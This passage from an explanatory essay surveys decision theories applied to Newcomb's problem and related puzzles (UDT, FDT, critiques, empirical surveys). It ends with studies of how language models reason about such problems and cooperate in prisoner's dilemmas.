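while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Causal and evidential theorists keep their $100, because both take it as given that the coin landed tails. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes the answer under TDT as apparently undefined. The new node does not solve the problem by itself, since a player who has ruled out heads will give no weight to what the computation would have earned there.

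The programmer Wei Dai proposed not ruling out heads. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives all its memories and observations as an input, X. The world is a larger program that runs S at various points and may run logically equivalent algorithms elsewhere. For each possible output, S computes how the whole program would run if S gave that output on X, then picks the output with the highest expected utility. S never resets the probability of heads to zero. The approach later became known on LessWrong as updateless decision theory (UDT).

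Dai wrote out the mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If the AI's answer to tails is to pay, and Omega predicts perfectly, it ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If its answer is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. (Dai's version swaps heads and tails.)

An updateless player can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the AI has to state the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. Its best answer after each sequence of draws is the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is also the answer ordinary updating gives. But Dai's algorithm chooses the response to an observation that is best across all the ways the world might go, including those the observation rules out.

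This makes the starting probabilities very important. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If *q* is the probability of meeting the second being and 1 − *q* that of meeting Omega, a policy of paying is better only when 4,950(1 − *q*) > 10,000*q*, which means *q* must be below about 33%. Others replied that in Nesov's story you have already met Omega, so the other being is a remote possibility. But an updateless player isn't supposed to assume what has already happened when choosing a policy. To use the theory, you have to specify the earlier point from which you are judging the policy and what you believed then, and the story leaves out both.

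### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, working at MIRI, combined these ideas in functional decision theory (FDT), which they presented to academic philosophers. The work was part of MIRI's agent-foundations programme, which studied what a well-designed reasoning agent would be. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein explain that they wanted a decision theory for generally intelligent agents embedded in their environments, and thought it would have to handle questions about what would follow if something logically impossible were true.

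In FDT a decision is the output of a mathematical function. Let *P* be the agent's beliefs, *G* a graph of what depends on what, *x* its observations and *V* the value of the outcome. Write E for an expected value and do(...) for setting a node by hand. The causal and functional rules are then:

CDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(*V* given do(Act = *a*) and Observations = *x*)

FDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(*V* given do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

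A causal agent sets its physical act, while a functional agent sets the output of its decision function and lets everything that depends on that output change too. The causal agent takes an observation *x* as a fact about the world, but the functional agent uses *x* only to identify which output to set, namely the function's answer to *x*.

If the Predictor is 99% accurate, setting the output to "one box" makes the million 99% likely, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. This gives the same expected payoffs that an evidential theorist gets by treating the act as evidence, so a functional agent takes one box.

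The two methods give different answers in the smoking lesion problem, a version of Fisher's smoking case in which a lesion replaces the gene, the cancer is always fatal and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and survival is worth $1 million. If *c* is her probability of cancer, her options are:

Smoke: $1,000,000(1 − *c*) + $1,000

Refrain: $1,000,000(1 − *c*)

The same *c* appears in both lines because the cancer does not depend on a prediction of her decision. The lesion may affect which function she runs, but the function's output does not affect the lesion. So she smokes, and for the same reason Nozick's man can choose the academic life without worrying about who his father is.

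FDT therefore gives one-boxers the distinction they needed, but its advice depends on how the Predictor works. If the Predictor relies on a gene that is common among one-boxers and never models their reasoning, the player is in the same position as in the disease case, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Nozick's version of the problem doesn't specify how the Predictor makes its predictions.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused", since the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires, and they grant that evidential theorists can use the tickle defence. They prefer an example that Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015. There is a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends you a letter only if either there are no termites and you will respond by paying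 $1,000, or there are termites and you will not pay. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. But a policy of paying does nothing about termites and costs $1,000 whenever there are none. Causal and functional agents refuse, while the evidential agent pays even when she is fully aware of her own motives.

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, you can see that both boxes are full, and the Predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected you to leave the thousand on seeing this. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes. A functional agent takes only the second, because it reasons that if its decision function output "both boxes", the second box would probably be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver will rescue you from the desert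 only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 once you are safe in town. Many people think you should pay the driver, yet would take both transparent boxes. The payoffs have the same structure, although gratitude and the duty to keep a promise may partly explain why people judge the cases differently.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it, and then published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his examples, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face such a threat again. Under FDT you refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

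However, FDT doesn't always lead to refusal. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, the expected loss from a policy of refusing is $1 million times the chance that the blackmailer threatens you by mistake. Paying means a certain loss of $1, so refusing is better only if that chance is below one in a million. Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, and his objection stands for a blackmailer that reliable.

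He also doubted that functional agents do better overall, because anyone who actually faces the threat or sees the full boxes does better by following CDT. Functional agents do better only if we also count the situations they avoid or get into because of how they would choose. Even then, they might lose if somebody set out to punish users of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that any theory can lose in this way, and claimed an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what you do and not on how you decide. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. One of their puzzles is a game that penalises anyone who acts as a copy of a functional agent would, which is plainly unfair even though its outcome depends only on behaviour.

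In Schwarz's most original example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably not exist. He values existing even in misery, so under FDT he has children. Schwarz concludes that agents who follow FDT have much worse lives in this case than agents who follow causal decision theory. A defender could answer that a family of causal agents would have died out, but the defender would again be counting people who never get to make the choice.

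William MacAskill described a higher-stakes problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will kill you if you take that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A Predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because it expected you to take the right one. If it had expected you to take the left box, it would have put nothing in either. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* adds that you are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect your reputation or any later prediction. Under FDT you take the bomb. A policy of taking the left box carries a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death, and a policy of taking the right box costs $100, so the first is better unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

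*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* reports MacAskill's objection that FDT violates "guaranteed payoffs", the principle that when you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the better one. Defenders reply that we should judge a policy by how it does across all the cases that might arise, and that people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb there. The same reasoning favours paying Omega $100 after tails, so anyone who accepts it in that case needs a reason to abandon it when following it means death. But this reasoning does little to help the person looking at the bomb, who knows that the Predictor has made its one mistake.

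MacAskill also questioned whether there is always a fact about which function a system is computing. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of two calculators that must agree because they are adding the same numbers. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and vice versa. It may be doing different sums, or the same sums in another notation, depending on what its users take the sign to mean. If the Predictor's model of you is only roughly like you, FDT needs a criterion for whether the model counts as running your function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right once we assume that the Predictor and the player depend on the same function. That may be true, but MacAskill was asking when we are entitled to make that assumption.

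Another problem arises even when two systems clearly compute the same function. If a function returns "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so an agent who asks what would happen if it returned "both boxes" is supposing something impossible. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By ordinary logic, if the function returned "both boxes", the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He suggests that the player instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes", which is false of some people but not impossible.

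Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true. This reply works for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its decision, but not for one that already knows what its function returns. They also argue that causal theorists are no better off in a deterministic world, where a person can perform only one act and still has to imagine performing others. But imagining a different act requires only a different past or a small break in the laws of nature, which is easier to make sense of than different mathematics.

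In Newcomb's own variant, the second box holds a number, and the player wins the money if it is prime. An agent who follows functional decision theory, like Nozick's believer in backward causation, need only suppose that the Predictor would have written down a different number. But to suppose this, she must also suppose that her decision function has a different output, and that output is as fixed as whether a given number is prime.

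### An experiment with a learning agent

Some recent work tests such ideas in running programs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards. Such programs usually assume that their surroundings do not respond to their policy, but a Predictor does. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework for uncertainty where there is no good basis for assigning probabilities. It keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. When it learns something, it also records the value at stake in the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices fit its original plan, which is similar to the consistency that updateless theorists want.

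For Newcomb's problem, the researchers put $1 in the first box and $10 or nothing in the second. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box, and a Predictor of accuracy *α* forecasts one-boxing with probability (2*α* − 1)*p* + (1 − *α*). The expected reward is

10 × [(2*α* − 1)*p* + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*),

which rises with *p* when *α* is above 0.55. This agrees with Lewis's threshold of (1 + *r*)/2 for a smaller prize worth a tenth of the larger. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above 55% accuracy and both boxes below it.

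The result is weaker evidence for a new decision theory than it may seem. The researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and they acknowledge that an evidential agent would also take one box. A causal theorist could accept the result too. The program passes the agent's chosen policy to the simulated game, where the Predictor reads it before filling the box, so the choice of policy affects what the box contains.

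The worst-case rule made more difference in a gambling test without a Predictor, where the option with the higher reward could carry a rare but catastrophic loss. When 99% of the simulated worlds had this trap, Aryal and colleagues recorded a catastrophe in 4% of the infra-Bayesian agent's runs, compared with 65% for a conventional agent that initially assigned a 99% probability to there being no trap. A conventional agent with accurate initial probabilities did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it a median of 39.6 points short of the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed conventional agent.

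## Where the positions disagree and what evidence there is

Evidential and functional decision theorists share an argument for taking one box. When the Predictor is accurate, people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, and everybody knows this beforehand.

### The argument from riches

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their second box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the Predictor *pre*-rewards irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone has done anything to earn it. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe makes the same complaint as Joyce's Rachel, that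 the one-boxer had more money in front of her.

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers also have to accept this excuse, and concluded that they don't, because no Predictor could carry out an announced plan to reward the choice that evidential theory condemns. Suppose the Predictor announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to make that choice. If the condemned choice is taking one box, then taking one box is now evidence that the million is there, and evidential theory recommends it. The same reasoning applies if the condemned choice is taking both. Evidential theorists can therefore never foresee that they will end up poor for having chosen rationally. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the argument from riches ends in a standoff.

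Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, tried to find a case in which the causal theorist could easily have avoided the loss. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. She is right 75% of the time, and you have no way of choosing at random. Whichever box you buy has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so you can expect to lose a quarter:

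0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A causal theorist buys a box anyway. The seller can have expected the theorist to buy at most one box, so at least one contains $3. The theorist must therefore think that at least one of the boxes has a 50% or higher chance of containing money, and by the causal formula, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The theorist also knows in advance that, after paying, they will think the box is probably empty.

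Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. A causal theorist expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

One reply is that nobody could predict a true causal theorist well enough. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the $3 prize, and people are fairly predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors. If the buyer chooses by tossing a coin, the seller can watch for that and empty both boxes. Other causal theorists might accept the loss or amend their theory, for instance by requiring a buyer in this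 position to randomise. They can also defend the payment on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that even an evidential theorist would pay it if she expected to follow causal theory on Tuesday, so the problem is Tuesday's purchase.

A causal theorist can defend the purchase much as Lewis defended taking both boxes. If the buyer refuses, the seller probably predicted it, in which case both boxes contain $3 and the buyer has turned down a sure profit of $2. But the buyer's position is more awkward than the two-boxer's, because the two-boxer can say that nothing he could have done would have got him the million, while the buyer could have avoided his loss by not buying.

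### Whether the problem is fully specified

Wolpert and Benford think that the two sides disagree because they are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the probability of any combination of choice and prediction is

*P*(choice) × *P*(prediction given choice).

You set the first factor and the Predictor's skill fixes the second. If the Predictor is good enough, you do best by making it certain that you will take one box. In the two-boxer's game, the probability is

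*P*(choice) × *P*(prediction).

You set the first factor, the Predictor sets the second, and neither affects the other. So whatever the Predictor does, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

You can't play both games at once. Suppose the Predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and you are equally likely to do either. You will then take one box 90% of the time when it has predicted one-boxing, but only 10% of the time when it has predicted two-boxing. So your choice and the prediction are not independent, but the second game requires them to be. With a Predictor better than chance, the two descriptions agree only if you are certain what you will do. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed", and that it has a single correct answer once the game is specified. Their analysis does not depend on the order of events.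 If the "prediction" came after the choice, the one-boxer would worry that the Predictor had seen his choice, and the two-boxer would assume he could hide it.

But most two-boxers do not assume that their choice is statistically independent of the prediction. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that the second game discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the Predictor has some skill. Causal theorists accept that the prediction is correlated with the choice and deny only that the choice causes the prediction, so a two-boxer can accept every probability in the one-boxer's game and still take both boxes. Wolpert and Benford say their solution does not need the idea of causation, but it does not settle the original dispute over which probabilities should guide the choice.

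Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also blames the deadlock on vagueness, but for him the vague part is what it means for a decision theory to do well. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and who wants to know which would earn people the most on average. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if people follow causal rather than evidential theory. With Newcomb's sums, the average advantage of causal theory is

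$1,000 − $1,000,000Δ,

so causal theory does better when Δ is below 0.001.

Δ can be zero even when the Predictor is accurate. A Predictor who goes by age, sex and education may do well in the current population, but none of these would change if everyone took a course in evidential theory. Δ would then be zero, and the course would cost each former two-boxer $1,000 without putting a million in anybody's box. If the Predictor goes by eye movements or brain activity, which might change with the way people decide, Δ could be large and the course could make former two-boxers rich.

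Sjölander's analysis identifies a fact about the Predictor that the usual story omits and that someone could in principle measure. But the policy-maker acts before the Predictor does, and causal theorists already agreed that becoming a one-boxer at that stage is beneficial. They can support teaching people to take one box and still take both themselves when they face the boxes. Evidential theorists can also object, because judging theories by the effects of imposing them already applies a causal standard.

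### Whether it could happen

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, has called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal disagrees, and describes a Predictor that uses only ordinary statistics. It sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To learn how often each category takes one box, it stages games with real people and lies to them about its record. If it can't achieve the accuracy it claimed, it repeats the process with lower claims until one is true.

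In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where only 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. The Predictor predicts that everyone in the smaller category and a random 13.9% of those in the larger will take one box. It then correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far more than the 50.05% needed for the two theories to conflict.

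It is harder to ensure that players think the 77% applies to them. Neal criticises a published story in which a forecaster asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the second box is empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence. A careful Predictor would hide its categories from the players. Neal concedes that players may still know things about themselves that make them feel atypical, but his argument requires only a case that we can imagine without magic.

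Neal would take both boxes from this Predictor. He builds up to that answer with an impersonal version of the problem, in which the Predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It puts the million in every player's second box if most people in, say, Toronto would take one box, and in nobody's if most would take both. The players know that 80% would make the same choice, but not which choice. If you think of yourself as a typical Torontonian, your choice is 80% likely to match the majority's, and under evidential theory you should take one box. Yet every player's second box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, and the argument from riches favours taking both. Neal thinks that prisoner's dilemmas and large elections resemble this game more than Newcomb's original. He would betray his partner and, if he cared only about the result, stay at home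 on election day.

In the version with categories, many things could connect your choice with the forecast, such as your upbringing, your genes or the books that people like you tend to read. Neal argues that if you knew exactly what the connection was, you would clearly take both boxes. Since that holds for every possible connection, you should take both even without knowing which one is real. Ahmed rejects this kind of argument because once you found out, your choice would no longer be evidence about what is in the box. Neal answers with a smoking case in which the lesion affects how people make decisions, not what they desire. An evidential theorist would apparently pay to learn whether she had the lesion and then smoke regardless of the answer. Neal finds this clearly irrational.

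The impersonal game is a good reason to distrust the bare rule of doing whatever would be the best news. It is a weaker objection to taking one box because one-boxers get rich, since one-boxers do get rich when the Predictor uses categories. Functional decision theorists may well agree with Neal about that Predictor, because it never models anyone's reasoning.

Neal gives a different answer for a Predictor who is almost never wrong. He argues that statistics could not achieve 99.99% accuracy, and that the Predictor would have to simulate each player's thoughts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already considered what this would mean for the player in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He imagines a player who remembers a hated summer camp counsellor, counts the letters in a few words from the memory, and takes one box because the total is odd. To foresee this, the Predictor would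 need to reproduce so much of the player that the simulation would be another copy of him. Aaronson concludes that when you stand in front of the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the real player or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the Predictor puts the million in the box.

Neal works out what causal theory recommends to such a player. Suppose you are equally likely to be either one. If you are real, taking one box loses you $1,000. If you are simulated, it gains the real player $1 million. The average advantage of taking one box is

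0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500,

so causal theory recommends one box, and nothing has to travel back in time. By the same formula, any chance above about 0.1% that you are the simulation is enough.

This depends on the simulation being conscious, with experiences just like yours, and on your caring what the real player gets even if you are not that player. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care. But if you didn't, you would decide as though you were real, and causal theory would again recommend both boxes. He also doubts that anybody could simulate every human being so closely, partly because quantum physics rules out perfect copies. An AI can be copied, but Neal is not sure that the right choice for an AI is the right one for a person.

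A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that the Predictor has to forecast only one decision, which may take much less than a copy of the whole person. If Aaronson's argument became famous, the Predictor could check whether you knew and accepted it. In that case no simulation of you would exist, so you couldn't be one, and the argument would give you no reason to take one box.

### What people and language models choose

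In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2% towards one (the one-box figure is from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*). *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks down the answers of 1,071 philosophers, including 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% one. Decision theorists presumably know the arguments best, which is some reason to take their opinion seriously. But the sample is small, and people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to enter the field or stay in it. Gardner's correspondents, mostly non-specialists, had favoured one box by 60% to 25%.

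A single survey question also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their view. Nozick argued in 1993 that nearly everyone will switch if the sums change enough, so a survey that asks about one pair of prizes may put people in opposing camps when they differ only in how much weight they give each argument. The Predictor's accuracy may matter too. In 1969 Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the Predictor were right 60% of the time, whereas Neal thinks many people would take only one.

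Neal also discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 40 people actually choose. They told participants that a program from MIT had studied their earlier answers and predicted their choice. Supposedly, 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of two-boxers. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. The program did not exist. The prizes were worth about a dollar, so people had little reason to think hard. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from the earlier answers, though they picked the rule using data from the same 40 people.

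The psychologists suspected that one-boxers were engaging in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if they could influence something already settled. They had noticed that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, but would betray if they knew it, whichever it was. An evidential theorist can explain this pattern without quasi-magical thinking, because once you know the other player's choice, your own is no longer evidence about it.

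Researchers have also put Newcomb-like problems to language models. A 2025 study by Oesterheld and colleagues, cited in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), found that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to evidential theory. Anthropic later saw the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7. The trend might mean that better reasoners tend to prefer evidential theory, that more capable models have picked up more from what one-boxers have written, or that their training has changed in some other way. We can't tell which from the correlation alone.

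Kundu and colleagues tested whether models act on such reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player essentially every time. Six of the nine always betrayed at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate agent it could not influence, as a causal theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, and never at 100%.

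The researchers also told models that the similarity score came from a particular test, such as the set of Newcomb-like questions. If models cooperated because similarity was evidence about what the other player would do, agreement on decision theory should have counted for more than agreement on everyday interests, but the choice of test made little difference. Several models even cooperated when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

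In a further test, Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models actually gave the same answers and told the models these scores before they played. The models obtained about 43% of the possible gain from cooperating when the scores came from the Newcomb-like questions, and 73% when they came from questions about moral choices. Models that agree about Newcomb's problem may agree that they should betray each other, so a high score on those questions is not by itself a reason to expect cooperation.
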